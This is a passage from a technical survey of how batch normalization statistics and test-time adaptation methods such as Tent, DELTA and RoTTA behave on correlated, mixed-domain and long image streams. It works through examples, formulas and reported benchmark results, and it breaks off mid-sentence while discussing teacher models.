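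With a variance of 1 instead of 2, the layer's output is 1.41 times too large. This doesn't change any prediction in the example, where only the sign matters, but in a real network it changes the channels' relative weights. When each batch contains a single class, a channel's output is too large by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the between-class share of the variance. A later layer that gave equal weight to a channel with $\rho=0.5$ and one with $\rho=0.1$ would in effect weight the first 34% more, relative to the second, than it did in training.

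The remedy is one extra term in the update:

$$\sigma^2_t = (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2_{t-1} + \alpha\,\sigma^2_{\text{batch}} + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(m_{\text{batch}}-m_{t-1}\right)^2$$

Xiao and Snoek list the same term in a formula for blending source with test statistics. *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also includes it when blending the two, but omits it from the running average over test batches. Zhao and colleagues average the standard deviations, which can only lower the estimate further. Including the term also causes a problem after a change of domain. If fog shifts the mean by $b$, mixing old and new images inflates the variance by up to $b^2/4$, peaking one half-life after the change.

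In a shuffled stream, a batch of $n$ images captures on average only a fraction $1-1/n$ of the variance between images, so single images capture none of it. When Su and colleagues ran their running average on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, the error rose from 35.8% with batches of 16 to 37.7% with four, 41.2% with two and 52.8% with one. Most of the increase comes at the smallest batch sizes, where the most variance is missing. The missing variance may explain the increase, but perhaps not all of it, because they also changed $\alpha$ with the batch size.

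### What averaging repairs on correlated streams

The strongest result for averaging without gradient updates is from Zhao and colleagues (2023). On a correlated CIFAR100-C stream at severity 5, test-batch statistics gave 27.3% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for the source model. A running average with $\alpha=0.05$ raised accuracy to 63.5%, 1.3 points below its result on the shuffled stream. Predictions were also spread across classes about as evenly as on the shuffled stream. On images with Gaussian noise, the most predicted class received 130 more images than the least predicted, against 122 more when shuffled.

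The average's memory suits this stream, which consists of ten pieces of about 1,000 images (eight batches of 128) each. Its half-life of 14 batches spans nearly two pieces. Averaging raised accuracy from 25.3% to 64.8% on pixelated images, but it did worse than the source model on impulse noise (55.2% against 60.6%) and slightly worse on motion blur, zoom blur, elastic distortion and JPEG compression.

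Gong and colleagues found a weaker fix in 2022 when they tested ONDA, a 2018 method by Massimiliano Mancini and colleagues that updates the BN statistics with a running average. The table shows ONDA's error on their correlated streams and its difference, in percentage points, from each of the two alternatives.

| Stream | Error with ONDA | Against test-batch statistics | Against the source model |
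|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 63.6% | −9.8 | +21.3 |
| CIFAR100-C | 49.6% | −15.4 | −17.0 |
| ImageNet-C, sorted by class | 89.0% | −7.9 | +2.9 |
| KITTI with rain | 26.3% | −9.1 | +14.0 |
| HARTH | 69.3% | +0.7 | +6.7 |
| ExtraSensory | 48.2% | −7.8 | −2.0 |

On CIFAR10-C, averaging with ONDA lowered the error from 73.4% to 63.6%, but the unadapted source model had an error of only 42.3%. On brightened images alone, the source model had 8.5% error and ONDA had 55.6%.

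ONDA ran with $\alpha=0.1$ and an update frequency of 10. Its running average has a half-life of 6.6 updates, which is about 66 images if it updates every ten images and about 420 if each update uses a full test batch of 64. Both are far shorter than the roughly 1,700 images in the 2023 experiment.

The difference between the two CIFAR benchmarks is consistent with this explanation. Each corruption has 1,000 images per class in CIFAR10-C and 100 in CIFAR100-C, so runs of one class can be ten times as long in CIFAR10-C, long enough to outlast ONDA's memory. ONDA came within 3.1 points of its shuffled-stream error on CIFAR100-C but was 42 points away on CIFAR10-C.

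In sorted ImageNet-C, the runs are only 50 images long, but each of the 1,000 classes appears in just one run. A running average with a memory of a few hundred images therefore never covers more than a small part of the mix of classes seen in training.

Later results have the same pattern. In 2024, Tomar and colleagues tested robust BN, a running-average layer from 2023, on correlated streams. It lowered the error on CIFAR10-C from 76.0% with test-batch statistics to 54.3%, still above the source model's 43.5%. Its error was lower than the source model's on CIFAR100-C (44.6% against 46.5%) and ImageNet-C (71.3% against 82.0%).

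### Class diversity and the choice of α

Su and colleagues argue that averaging works because it restores class diversity, the number of different classes that contribute to the statistics. This explains why a memory of 420 images might be plenty for ten well-mixed classes but far too short for 1,000. Their formula for the expected number of classes in a batch of $N$ images, with $K$ classes in total, simplifies to $NK/(N+K-1)$. For ten classes, it gives 1.82 with two images and 9.34 with 128.

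The formula is stated for independent images with equally likely classes, but it is wrong for that case. The correct expected number of classes in a batch is $K(1-(1-1/K)^N)$. With ten classes, this gives 8.1 for 16 images, where the stated formula gives 6.4, and practically all ten for 128. The stated formula treats every possible set of class counts in the batch as equally likely. That describes a stream whose class shares are random and uneven, so the formula suits a mildly skewed stream better than the shuffled one it was meant for.

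One rule chooses the running average's $\alpha$ automatically from 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. It pools the images from all batches whose weight is still at least a tenth of the newest one's, which is 21 batches at $\alpha=0.1$, and favors an $\alpha$ that makes this pool about as diverse as a training batch. A penalty on the size of the pool keeps the memory short. With batches of four on CIFAR-10-C, the rule selects $\alpha=0.1$, and the reported error on shuffled images fell from 31.6% with test-batch statistics to 21.3%.

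With batches of 64, the rule from Su and colleagues selects $\alpha=1$, which means no memory of earlier batches, and the error is 20.8% with or without their averaging. That is sensible for shuffled images. But the rule depends only on the batch size and the number of classes, so it would also switch the memory off for a correlated stream with batches of 64, where Gong and colleagues saw test-batch statistics fail. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they assume i.i.d. samples. A rule for correlated streams would need an estimate of run length, which is hard to get without labels.

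### Whether the error grows over a long stream

As long as the network's weights stay fixed, a running average cannot get steadily worse. The averaging weights in the sum above are positive and add up to one, so the running mean always lies between the smallest and largest of the batch means and the starting value. In the two-class example, it stays between −1 and +1 however long the stream is. An unusual run of images distorts the average, but the distortion then fades at the rate set by $\alpha$.

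The influence of past inputs fades more slowly in a deep network than in a single BN layer, because each layer computes its statistics on features that earlier layers have normalized with their own running averages. Later layers don't affect earlier ones, so once the first layer's average has recovered from an unusual run of inputs, the second layer receives correctly normalized features and its average can recover too.

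The bound would also hold for a plain cumulative average, which weights every batch so far equally, but the lag would grow without limit. After 1,000 foggy batches, it would take 1,000 clear ones to make up half of the average.

Two experiments address this question, but both are weaker tests than they look. Tomar and colleagues compared resetting the model before each corruption with keeping its state through all 15 corruptions. Normalizing with test-batch statistics gave 76.0% error on CIFAR10-C in both settings, which is inevitable because a layer that uses only the current batch has no state to carry over.

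The informative row is robust BN, which keeps a running average. Its error with and without resets was 54.3% and 54.7% on CIFAR10-C, 44.6% and 44.9% on CIFAR100-C, and 71.3% in both cases on ImageNet-C. Carrying old statistics across 14 changes of corruption therefore raised error by at most 0.4 points. But these are averages over the whole stream, so a drop in accuracy confined to the last few corruptions would barely show. Each CIFAR stream also ends after 150,000 images, which a camera at 30 frames per second produces in 83 minutes.

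In the other experiment, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran a CIFAR-10 classifier through 256 batches without a reset. The stream cycled through six corruptions at severity 5, 32 batches at a time, so Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice, with 160 batches in between. Refreshing the statistics gave 72.46% accuracy on Gaussian noise both times and 85.94% on motion blur both times. Tent, which also updates the affine parameters, went from 74.37% to 76.37% on noise and from 86.52% to 86.67% on blur.

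Guha Majumdar and Saha's BN layers use current-batch statistics, so the figures for refreshing alone stay unchanged by design, as they did for Tomar and colleagues. The Tent result shows that 160 batches of other corruptions need not damage the affine parameters, at least for one network on one benchmark. Guha Majumdar and Saha list longer streams, mixed severities and more abrupt switching as untested. They also varied only the corruption, so the experiment doesn't cover long runs of one class.

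## Batches that mix several domains

In the streams described so far, each batch contained one kind of corruption. But a model that serves several cameras can receive foggy, noisy and clean images in the same batch. This mixing causes errors even when the classes are balanced.

### One mean and one variance for two domains

In the earlier two-class example, values from class A average +1 and values from class B average −1, both with variance 1. If half the images come from a domain that adds 3 to every value and the other half from one that subtracts 3, classes A and B have means of +4 and +2 in the first domain and −2 and −4 in the second.

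The shared mean is 0 and the shared variance is 11, with 2 from the variance within each domain and 9 from the spread of the domain means around 0. With the threshold at 0, the classifier assigns nearly every image from the first domain to A and nearly every image from the second to B. About half of the assignments in each domain are correct, so the error is 48.9%. With separate statistics for each domain, the thresholds would be +3 and −3, and the error would return to 15.9%.

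| Domain offsets | Shared variance | Gap between classes after normalization | Error with shared statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1.41 | 15.9% |
| ±0.5 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 18.8% |
| ±1 | 3 | 1.15 | 26.1% |
| ±2 | 6 | 0.82 | 42.1% |
| ±3 | 11 | 0.60 | 48.9% |

The third column shows a second problem. Dividing by a standard deviation that mostly reflects the difference between domains shrinks the difference between classes, so the channel has less influence on later layers than it did in training. A larger batch doesn't help, because it only estimates the same mixed statistics more precisely. Counting predictions doesn't reveal the problem either, because half of them are A, as they should be.

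Whether mixed statistics beat the source statistics depends on the size of the shift. Suppose half the images are clean and fog adds $b$ to the other half. The mixed mean is then off by $b/2$ for both halves. At $b=2$, the error is 26.1% with the mixed statistics and 29.0% with the source statistics. Above roughly $b=2.6$ the source statistics do better, and at $b=6$ their error is 32.9%, against 48.9% for the mixed statistics. The source statistics still classify the clean half properly, while the mixed statistics greatly increase the error on that half without correcting the foggy half.

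### Domains that follow one another

If the two domains arrive one after the other, each batch contains only one domain, but the running average lags after the switch because the system has no signal for when to discard the old average.

With $\alpha=0.05$, when a stream switches from the +3 domain to the −3 domain, the running mean covers half the distance in 14 batches (one half-life), but the error is still about 49%. It is 33.6% after 28 batches and 19.9% after 45. When the shift is large compared with the gap between the classes, the error barely falls until the running mean has lost most of the old domain's contribution.

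If the domains instead alternate from batch to batch, the running mean stays close to 0 and the error stays near 49% indefinitely. Domains that alternate faster than the running average's memory have the same effect on it as a mixed batch.

This lag appears in the benchmark results for single corruptions but not in the averages over whole streams. Tomar and colleagues (2024) tested their UnMix-TNS layer, which maintains several sets of running statistics, on correlated CIFAR10-C streams with and without a reset before each corruption. Its average error was almost the same, 27.0% with resets and 26.8% without. The stream begins with three kinds of noise and then moves to defocus blur. Without resets, the error was 30.8% instead of 35.9% on the second kind of noise, where the carried-over statistics were useful, but 36.0% instead of 20.4% on defocus blur. For Robust BN, which keeps a single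 running average, the error without resets was 2.2 points higher on defocus blur and no more than 0.7 points higher on any other corruption.

Statistics from the wrong domain can reduce a network's accuracy to chance. In 2026, *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* reported results for a ResNet-50 trained on three kinds of noise from ImageNet-C and then given defocused images. With the statistics stored from impulse noise, its accuracy was 0.1%. Adapting to the defocused images, which includes re-estimating the statistics, raised it to 28.5%.

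### Mixed corruptions with correlated classes

Tomar and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed comparison on mixed batches. They pooled all 15 corruptions at severity 5, so each batch could contain several. The batches held 64 images for the CIFAR benchmarks and 16 for ImageNet-C. The first figure in each cell of the table is the error with one corruption at a time and a reset in between, and the second is the error on the mixed stream.

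| Normalization | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 43.5% → 43.5% | 46.5% → 46.5% | 82.0% → 82.0% |
| Test-batch statistics | 76.0% → 79.2% | 81.6% → 94.3% | 83.2% → 96.6% |
| Robust BN | 54.3% → 77.3% | 44.6% → 82.4% | 71.3% → 91.1% |
| Fixed blend of source and batch (α-BN) | 44.4% → 53.0% | 50.7% → 64.4% | 75.7% → 86.7% |
| Instance-aware BN | 29.1% → 29.1% | 55.7% → 55.7% | 85.0% → 85.0% |
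| UnMix-TNS | 27.0% → 41.9% | 39.2% → 50.1% | 70.6% → 84.3% |

On mixed batches, robust BN did far worse than the unadapted network on all three benchmarks. Instance-aware BN gives the same result in both columns because it corrects the source statistics with each image's own statistics and ignores the rest of the batch. On the mixed streams of CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-C, no method in the table beat the unadapted network. UnMix-TNS came closest. It used 128 sets of statistics instead of its usual 16, which Tomar and colleagues chose for mixed domains.

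They repeated the test on DomainNet-126, whose domains are photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings. Each network trained on one domain and classified the other three. When batches mixed those three domains, the error was 92.4% with test-batch statistics, 76.0% with robust BN, 44.4% with UnMix-TNS and 45.4% for the source model.

However, these figures don't isolate the effect of mixing. Every stream also had correlated classes, with $\delta=0.1$ on CIFAR10-C and 0.01 on the others, and the comparison has no shuffled mixed stream as a control. Accuracy with test-batch statistics was already low with one corruption at a time, so mixing could reduce it only a little further.

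The class correlation also seems to have been stronger in the mixed streams. One baseline, LAME, adjusts only the network's outputs so that similar images in a batch get similar labels, which works best when a batch contains few classes. Its error on CIFAR100-C was 35.2% with one corruption at a time and 3.8% on the mixed stream. Mixing corruptions can't make the images easier to classify, so the mixed batches probably contained far fewer classes. That would happen if the reordering pooled the 15 versions of each image, since runs of a class could then be up to 15 times as long. Some of robust BN's loss would then come from class runs that were longer than its memory.

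With test-batch statistics on CIFAR10-C, mixing domains lowered the error on brightened images from 72.0% to 43.4% but raised it on impulse noise from 80.1% to 97.6%, which is worse than random guessing (90%). A plausible explanation is that images of one class keep a strong class signal when brightened but a weak one under heavy noise. Subtracting the batch average would then leave some of the signal in the brightened images but make it negative in the noisy ones, moving them away from their own class. This can happen only when one class dominates the batch.

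### Which statistics the evaluation uses

The 2026 experiments with domain preview provide the missing control, though for networks that keep learning. A ResNet trains on one labelled domain after another. Before each new domain, it adapts to a "preview", an unlabelled stream from that domain. It is then evaluated on batches drawn from a shuffled pool of every domain seen so far, including the previewed one.

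The experiments use two evaluation protocols. The test-batch protocol, common in test-time adaptation, normalizes each image with the statistics of its evaluation batch. The batch-independent protocol uses fixed statistics from the preview, so no prediction depends on the other images in the batch. The table gives accuracy averaged over six benchmarks and two adaptation methods, Tent and ROID (a 2024 method with additional regularization). One set of networks trained without stored images, and the other replayed a buffer of 200 old images.

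| Statistics at evaluation | Evaluation batches | Accuracy, no buffer | Accuracy, with buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in training, no adaptation | either kind | 43.4% | 58.3% |
| Current evaluation batch | one domain each | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| Current evaluation batch | mixed | 53.9% | 58.0% |
| Estimated on the preview, then fixed | either kind | 41.9% | 44.4% |

The second and third rows differ only in batch composition, so mixing worsens the result by 7.0 points without a buffer and by 2.7 with one, much less than one might infer from the 2024 table. The buffer probably helps because it mixes old and new domains in the training batches, so the network's weights have already adjusted to shared statistics.

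The choice of protocol can change whether adaptation appears to help. Without a buffer, adaptation appears to gain 17.5 points on single-domain batches and 10.5 on mixed ones, but it loses 1.5 under the batch-independent protocol. With a buffer, the batch-independent loss is 13.9 points. This happens because the preview's statistics then apply to every image. Across a wider set of adaptation methods without a buffer, median accuracy on the preview domain rose from 30.4% to 56.4%, while accuracy on the domain the network had just learned fell by 27.5 points.

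The right protocol depends on the use. A camera that fills its own batches can legitimately normalize with them, and single-domain results describe that case. A server that pools requests from many cameras can't choose its batches, so single-domain results are too optimistic for it. Many older benchmark results use the test-batch protocol with one corruption at a time, which is the most favorable combination in the table.

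The ranking of methods can also change. On these shuffled mixed batches, ROID with ordinary test-batch statistics reached 54.4% accuracy without a buffer and 58.0% with one, compared with 47.1% and 49.2% for ROID with UnMix-TNS. In 2024, UnMix-TNS had led by wide margins. The networks and training differ, but this suggests that much of its earlier advantage came from handling correlated classes.

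### Separate statistics for each domain

One remedy is to store a separate mean and variance for each domain and channel. Domain-specific batch normalization, a 2019 method by Woong-Gi Chang and colleagues, does this but requires the domain of each test image, which a deployed system must infer.

In the example with offsets of ±3, an image's value is nearly enough to identify its domain. Assigning each image to the domain with the closer offset and using that domain's threshold gives 17.0% error, compared with 48.9% for shared statistics. With offsets of ±1, the same rule gives 31.9% error, worse than the 26.1% from shared statistics, because the domains overlap and many images get the wrong threshold. A domain detector therefore needs evidence from many channels.

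DOSE, the method proposed with the domain-preview experiments, gathers that evidence from each image separately. It computes the mean and log-variance of every channel in the input pixels and in the output of the network's first block, and collects them in a vector $s(x)$. The block comes from a frozen copy of the initial network, so later training cannot change the measurements. For each domain $d$, the system records the average and variance of every entry of $s$. These define a bell curve per entry and hence a likelihood $L_d$, which measures how typical the image is of that domain. If all recorded domains are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the image comes from domain $d$ is

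$$p_d = \frac{L_d}{\sum_k L_k}$$

Each BN layer weights the preview's statistics by the probability that the image comes from the preview, and the older domains' statistics by the remaining probability. No step needs labels, and the statistics take up about 0.2 MB per domain on a ResNet-50. The extra computation makes a ResNet's forward pass take 1.46 to 1.67 times as long.

Domain detection works when domains differ in appearance. It identified the right domain for 97% of images on a ten-class benchmark with strong corruptions, 79% on a similar one built from CIFAR-100, and 66% on DomainNet. It was right only 27% of the time, against 25% for guessing, on a benchmark whose domains differ only in which subclasses appear, such as different kinds of flower. Supplying the true domain changed the final accuracy by at most 0.7 points on average, so most mistakes are probably between domains with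 similar statistics.

Under the batch-independent protocol, DOSE raised median ResNet accuracy from 43.4% to 55.6% without a buffer and from 58.3% to 61.4% with one. Nearly half of the average gain, 3.7 of 7.7 points, remained when no adaptation method ran. DOSE gained almost nothing on the subclass benchmark.

Stored statistics also go out of date when the network's weights change. On a sequence of 14 CIFAR-100-C domains without a buffer, continuing training from the ROID-adapted weights gave 47.5% accuracy, while restoring the pre-adaptation weights each time gave 60.9%. When the weights were not restored, accuracy on the two oldest domains had fallen to 14.9% by the third task, because their stored means and variances described features that the network no longer produced.

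DOSE also relies on a preview that contains only the new domain. When half of the preview images came from older domains, its accuracy on the two benchmarks with strong corruptions fell from 73.1% to 71.5%. A filter that discarded images resembling an old domain raised this to 72.6%, but removed 33% of the new images along with 83% of the old ones. On DomainNet and the subclass benchmark, DOSE fell 1.4 and 0.6 points behind plain adaptation. ReservoirTTA (2025), by Guillaume Vray and colleagues, handles unannounced domains by grouping test images by style as they arrive and sending each group to its own adapted copy of the model. The domain-preview experiments included it, but rebuilt its groups for every preview, so they don't show how well it separates domains that arrive mixed from the start.

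## How wrong statistics and wrong pseudo-labels reinforce each other

A skewed batch distorts the normalization statistics, but the distortion fades once ordinary images return. If the distorted statistics cause wrong predictions, Tent and similar methods use those predictions to update $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and these changes do not fade by themselves when the statistics recover.

### One trip around the loop

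Suppose a camera sees 64 cats in a row. Normalizing with test-batch statistics subtracts each channel's average over these cats, so the model misclassifies some of them as dogs or trucks. Entropy minimization then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the model more confident in its predictions, including the wrong ones.

This happens in every BN layer, and each layer's output feeds the next. The deeper layers therefore receive inputs with a new mean and variance even if the next images are ordinary. BN computes its next statistics from these altered features, which shifts the predictions again, and the next gradient step uses those predictions.

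As ordinary images arrive, the cats soon stop affecting the mean and variance, but the effect of a gradient step does not fade in this way. Only later gradients can undo it, and those are computed from predictions that the earlier step has already changed.

### A correction that turns into an error

Suppose a layer should normalize a channel with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ but uses the wrong values $m$ and $s$. The affine parameters can hide the mistake completely if they change to

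$$\gamma' = \gamma\,\frac{s}{\sigma}, \qquad \beta' = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{m-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Substituting these gives $\gamma'(x-m)/s+\beta' = \gamma(x-\mu)/\sigma+\beta$, which is the correct output. But when the statistics return to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the same parameters give

$$\frac{s}{\sigma}\cdot\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta + \gamma\,\frac{m-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The last term is now an error. Before the correction, the wrong statistics shifted the output by $-\gamma(m-\mu)/s$. If $s=\sigma$, the new error has the same size and the opposite sign. The correction also changes the scale error from a factor of $\sigma/s$ to a factor of $s/\sigma$.

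In the earlier two-class example, a batch of pure A has $m=1$ and $s=1$, while the right values are $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1.41$. Starting from $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, the values that exactly correct this error are $\gamma'=0.71$ and $\beta'=0.71$. With these values, when balanced batches return, the decision threshold is −1.41 instead of 0, and the error is 33.4% instead of 15.9%. Nearly all the errors are in class B, where two thirds of the images are misclassified.

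Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2023) deliberately used this algebra in *DomainAdaptor*. They wanted to normalize with a blend of source and test-batch statistics, then fine-tune $\gamma$ and $\beta$ without labels, so that networks could classify image styles absent from training. The table gives accuracy.

| Statistics in the layer | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Test batch only | 80.5% | 82.0% |
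| Source only | 79.9% | 17.4% |
| Blend of both | 83.4% | 65.0% |
| Blend, rewritten into $\gamma$ and $\beta$ | 83.4% | 85.0% |

Fine-tuning changes the features that reach the deeper layers, but the stored source statistics still describe the old features. The loss grows with the weight given to these statistics. Test-batch statistics change with the features. In the last row, the layer normalizes with test-batch statistics alone, and the modified $\gamma$ and $\beta$ supply the effect of the source statistics. The first prediction is identical to the ordinary blend's, so the 20-point difference afterwards comes from how the layers respond to the parameter updates.

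Entropy minimization does not steer the parameters toward the right correction. In the all-A batch, the layer's output before any correction is $x-1$, which is distributed symmetrically around 0. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 50% at an output of 0 and a higher probability as the output rises. The entropy then peaks at 0 and falls equally on both sides, so the average gradient on $\beta$ is zero, although the correction requires $\beta=0.71$.

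The value $\beta = 0$ is also unstable, because a shift in either direction lowers the average entropy. Chance differences between batches determine which way $\beta$ moves, and later steps push it the same way, past 0.71 if it went up. The gradient for $\gamma$ points in the wrong direction, because the correction shrinks $\gamma$ but a larger $\gamma$ makes every prediction in this batch more confident. The two classes in the example overlap so much that even a balanced batch has lower entropy when $\beta$ leaves zero, so collapse can begin without skewed statistics.

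### Why Tent fails with a plain running average

In the 2023 experiments of Zhao and colleagues, running averages repaired most of the damage on the correlated CIFAR100-C stream, but combining them with Tent ruined the model even on shuffled images. The table gives accuracy at severity 5, where the unadapted model reaches 53.5%.

| Normalization | Shuffled, statistics only | Shuffled, with Tent's updates | Correlated, statistics only | Correlated, with Tent's updates |
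|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-batch statistics | 64.3% | 68.5% | 27.3% | 23.7% |
| Plain running average | 64.8% | 21.8% | 63.5% | 26.2% |
| Running average with renormalization | 64.8% | 68.8% | 63.5% | 64.1% |

The cause is computing the gradient without accounting for the normalization. Suppose one layer adds $\beta$ to every value and a later layer subtracts the mean of its inputs over the current batch. Any change in $\beta$ then cancels, so backpropagation through the subtraction gives $\beta$ a gradient of zero.

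The gradient calculation treats the running average as a constant. Suppose that, with the average fixed, a larger $\beta$ would raise the later layer's output and lower the entropy. The step increases $\beta$, and the output rises for a while. Over the next batches, the average catches up and removes the gain, and the same gradient appears again.

If $\beta$ grows by $\Delta$ per batch at $\alpha=0.05$, the running mean settles $19\Delta$ behind it, so the entropy stays lower only as long as $\beta$ keeps growing. The scale $\gamma$ can grow in the same way. Ioffe and Szegedy described this runaway growth during training in 2015.

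The remedy is test-time batch renormalization, which adapts a training method that Sergey Ioffe published in 2017. For a value $v$ in one channel, it computes

$$v^* = \frac{v-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}\,r + d, \qquad r=\frac{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}, \qquad d=\frac{\mu_{\text{batch}}-\mu_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}$$

and then applies $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as usual. Here $\mu_{\text{run}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ are the running averages. Multiplying out gives $(v-\mu_{\text{run}})/\sigma_{\text{run}}$, so the output is the same as with a plain running average. But backpropagation treats only $r$ and $d$ as constants and passes through $\mu_{\text{batch}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$, so the gradient again accounts for the cancellation. Ioffe's version also limits $r$ and $d$ and phases them in gradually. Zhao and colleagues dropped both precautions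 because they start from a trained model.

Both versions normalize with running averages, so the 47-point difference on the shuffled stream comes from the gradient updates. A normalization layer that works well on its own can therefore severely harm a model that also learns at test time.

The table also shows that learning can do harm when the statistics are bad. With test-batch statistics, Tent's updates add 4.2 points on the shuffled stream but subtract 3.6 on the correlated one. With renormalized running averages, they add 4.0 points on the shuffled stream and 0.6 on the correlated one, a gain within the variation between runs. Good statistics thus prevent the harm on the correlated stream but don't restore most of the benefit, probably because each gradient comes from images of only a few classes.

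### Predictions per class and the re-weighting of rare classes

Zhao and colleagues measured this class bias on CIFAR100-C images with Gaussian noise as the gap in prediction counts between the most and least predicted classes. On clean images, the unadapted model has a gap of only 46. The table gives the gap on the noisy images, with accuracy in parentheses.

| Method | Shuffled stream | Correlated stream |
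|---|---|---|
| Running-average statistics only | 122 (58.0%) | 130 (56.7%) |
| With Tent's updates and renormalization | 270 (62.2%) | 469 (57.1%) |
| With re-weighting as well | 122 (63.9%) | 165 (60.4%) |

On the correlated stream, Tent's updates more than triple the gap and raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. Zhao and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which unbalanced predictions skew the updates, which then make the predictions even more unbalanced.

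DELTA combines renormalization with a re-weighting method that keeps a vector $z$ of estimated class frequencies, starting from equal shares. An image with pseudo-label $k$ gets a loss weight proportional to $1/z_k$, and the weights are scaled to average one in each batch. If the model has recently predicted "cat" twice as often as "truck", a cat image counts half as much as a truck image. After each update, $z$ moves a small step toward the batch's average predicted probabilities.

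One experiment tests renormalization and re-weighting separately and together on an ImageNet-C stream that is both correlated ($\delta=0.5$) and imbalanced. Tent's accuracy is 22.5%. Renormalization alone raises it to 39.6%, re-weighting alone to 24.8%, and both together to 41.9%. Re-weighting therefore adds 2.3 points whether or not the statistics are corrected. If the two errors had strongly amplified each other, correcting one should have changed the gain from correcting the other. The gains are additive in these short runs, so evidence for reinforcement has to come from longer streams.

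Learning only from confident predictions can make the bias worse. Zhao and colleagues tested a variant of Tent that discards uncertain images and gives confident ones extra weight. On shuffled ImageNet-C images, its accuracy was 44.3%, compared with 42.7% for Tent. At $\delta=0.1$, its accuracy fell to 4.1%, compared with 12.1% for Tent and 18.0% for the unadapted model. Adding DELTA's two corrections raised the variant's accuracy to 43.2%.

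A strict filter can also almost stop learning. EATA, a 2022 method, skips images that are uncertain or similar to earlier ones. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's 2026 CIFAR10-C experiments, its accuracy differed from that of refreshed statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average.

On the YouTube video stream, where the correlation is natural, Tent reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the unadapted model. Adding DELTA raised Tent's accuracy to 75.7%, so most of the 24-point gain recovered accuracy that adaptation had lost, and only 1.7 points were an improvement over the unadapted model.

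### RoTTA's time course on CIFAR100-C

In *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, Yuan, Xie and Li (2023) ran 15 corruptions at severity 5 one after another, without a reset, to see how the error develops. The stream was correlated ($\delta=0.1$), with batches of 64. The table gives the error on six of the corruptions.

| Position in stream | Corruption | Source model | Test-batch statistics | Tent |
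|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motion blur | 30.8% | 48.5% | 53.3% |
| 2 | Snow | 39.5% | 54.0% | 77.6% |
| 3 | Fog | 50.3% | 58.9% | 93.0% |
| 4 | Shot noise | 68.0% | 56.2% | 96.5% |
| 8 | Brightness | 29.5% | 45.4% | 97.5% |
| 15 | Impulse noise | 39.4% | 58.8% | 98.3% |

With test-batch statistics, the error rises and falls with the difficulty of the corruptions. It is lowest on brightened images, halfway through the stream.

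Tent also normalizes with test-batch statistics, so the gap between the two columns shows how much error its parameter updates add. The gap is 4.8 points on the first corruption, 23.6 on the second, 34.1 on the third, and about 40 to 52 over the rest of the stream. Each corruption lasts 157 batches, so Tent reached 93% error within 500 updates, compared with 99% for random guessing. It didn't recover even on the easy brightened images, although their statistics were available immediately. Yuan and colleagues repeated the run with ten different orders of corruptions and got average errors of 93.2% for Tent and 52.9% for test-batch statistics, so the order doesn't explain the gap.

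On CIFAR10-C, most of the added error comes from the statistics. Using test-batch statistics alone raises average error from the source model's 43.5% to 75.2%, and Tent raises it further to 86.0%.

RoTTA averages 25.2% error on CIFAR10-C and 35.0% on CIFAR100-C. It combines running-average statistics, a memory of recent images balanced by predicted label, and cautious training with a slowly changing copy of the model. Replacing the running averages with test-batch statistics raised the error to 75.4% and 51.3%, close to the figures for test-batch statistics alone. Cautious training therefore prevented collapse but couldn't make up for wrong statistics. Replacing cautious training with plain entropy minimization, while keeping the running averages and the memory, raised the error to 78.2% and 95.0%.

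Runaway parameter growth may account for part of the 95.0% figure, because RoTTA's layer normalizes with a plain running average, the setup that failed on shuffled images in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The figure therefore doesn't prove that wrong pseudo-labels destroy a model whose statistics are sound.

### Better statistics did not always save Tent

Tent can fail even with more refined statistics. In 2024, Tomar and colleagues combined it with UnMix-TNS on a correlated ImageNet-C stream that ran through the corruptions in sequence, and the error was 88.2%, compared with 82.0% for the unadapted model. UnMix-TNS had reached 70.6% with a reset before each corruption and no gradient steps, so the gradient steps probably raised the error by more than the better statistics had lowered it.

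Shuffled streams give the clearest evidence that pseudo-label errors can accumulate without class skew. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) repeats standard benchmark streams 20 times without a reset and also uses CCC, a long benchmark in which corruptions blend gradually into one another. The table gives average accuracy with batches of 64.

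| Stream | Source model | Test-batch statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C, 20 passes | 56.5% | 79.1% | 20.1% |
| ImageNet-C, 20 passes | 18.0% | 31.4% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, toys and other renditions), 20 passes | 36.2% | 39.6% | 36.4% |
| DomainNet-126, 20 passes | 54.7% | 54.4% | 18.4% |
| CCC | 16.8% | 27.3% | 1.2% |

Tent ended up worse than the unadapted model on four of the five streams, while refreshing only the statistics never lost more than 0.3 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha's reassuring result comes from a run of only 256 batches, whereas twenty passes through CIFAR10-C take about 47,000 updates.

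Larger batches did not consistently prevent collapse in the long runs, although they are a common suggestion for stabilizing the updates and Maharana and colleagues list them as one option. Tent collapsed on CIFAR10-C both with batches of 10 (39.0% accuracy) and with batches of 64 (20.1%).

### Teacher models that only delay collapse

Many methods try to break the loop by taking pseudo-labels from a second network. A "student" learns by gradient steps, and a "teacher" with the same architecture supplies its targets. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. If the teacher keeps a share $\kappa$ of its old weights at each step, usually 0.999, then after $n$ steps

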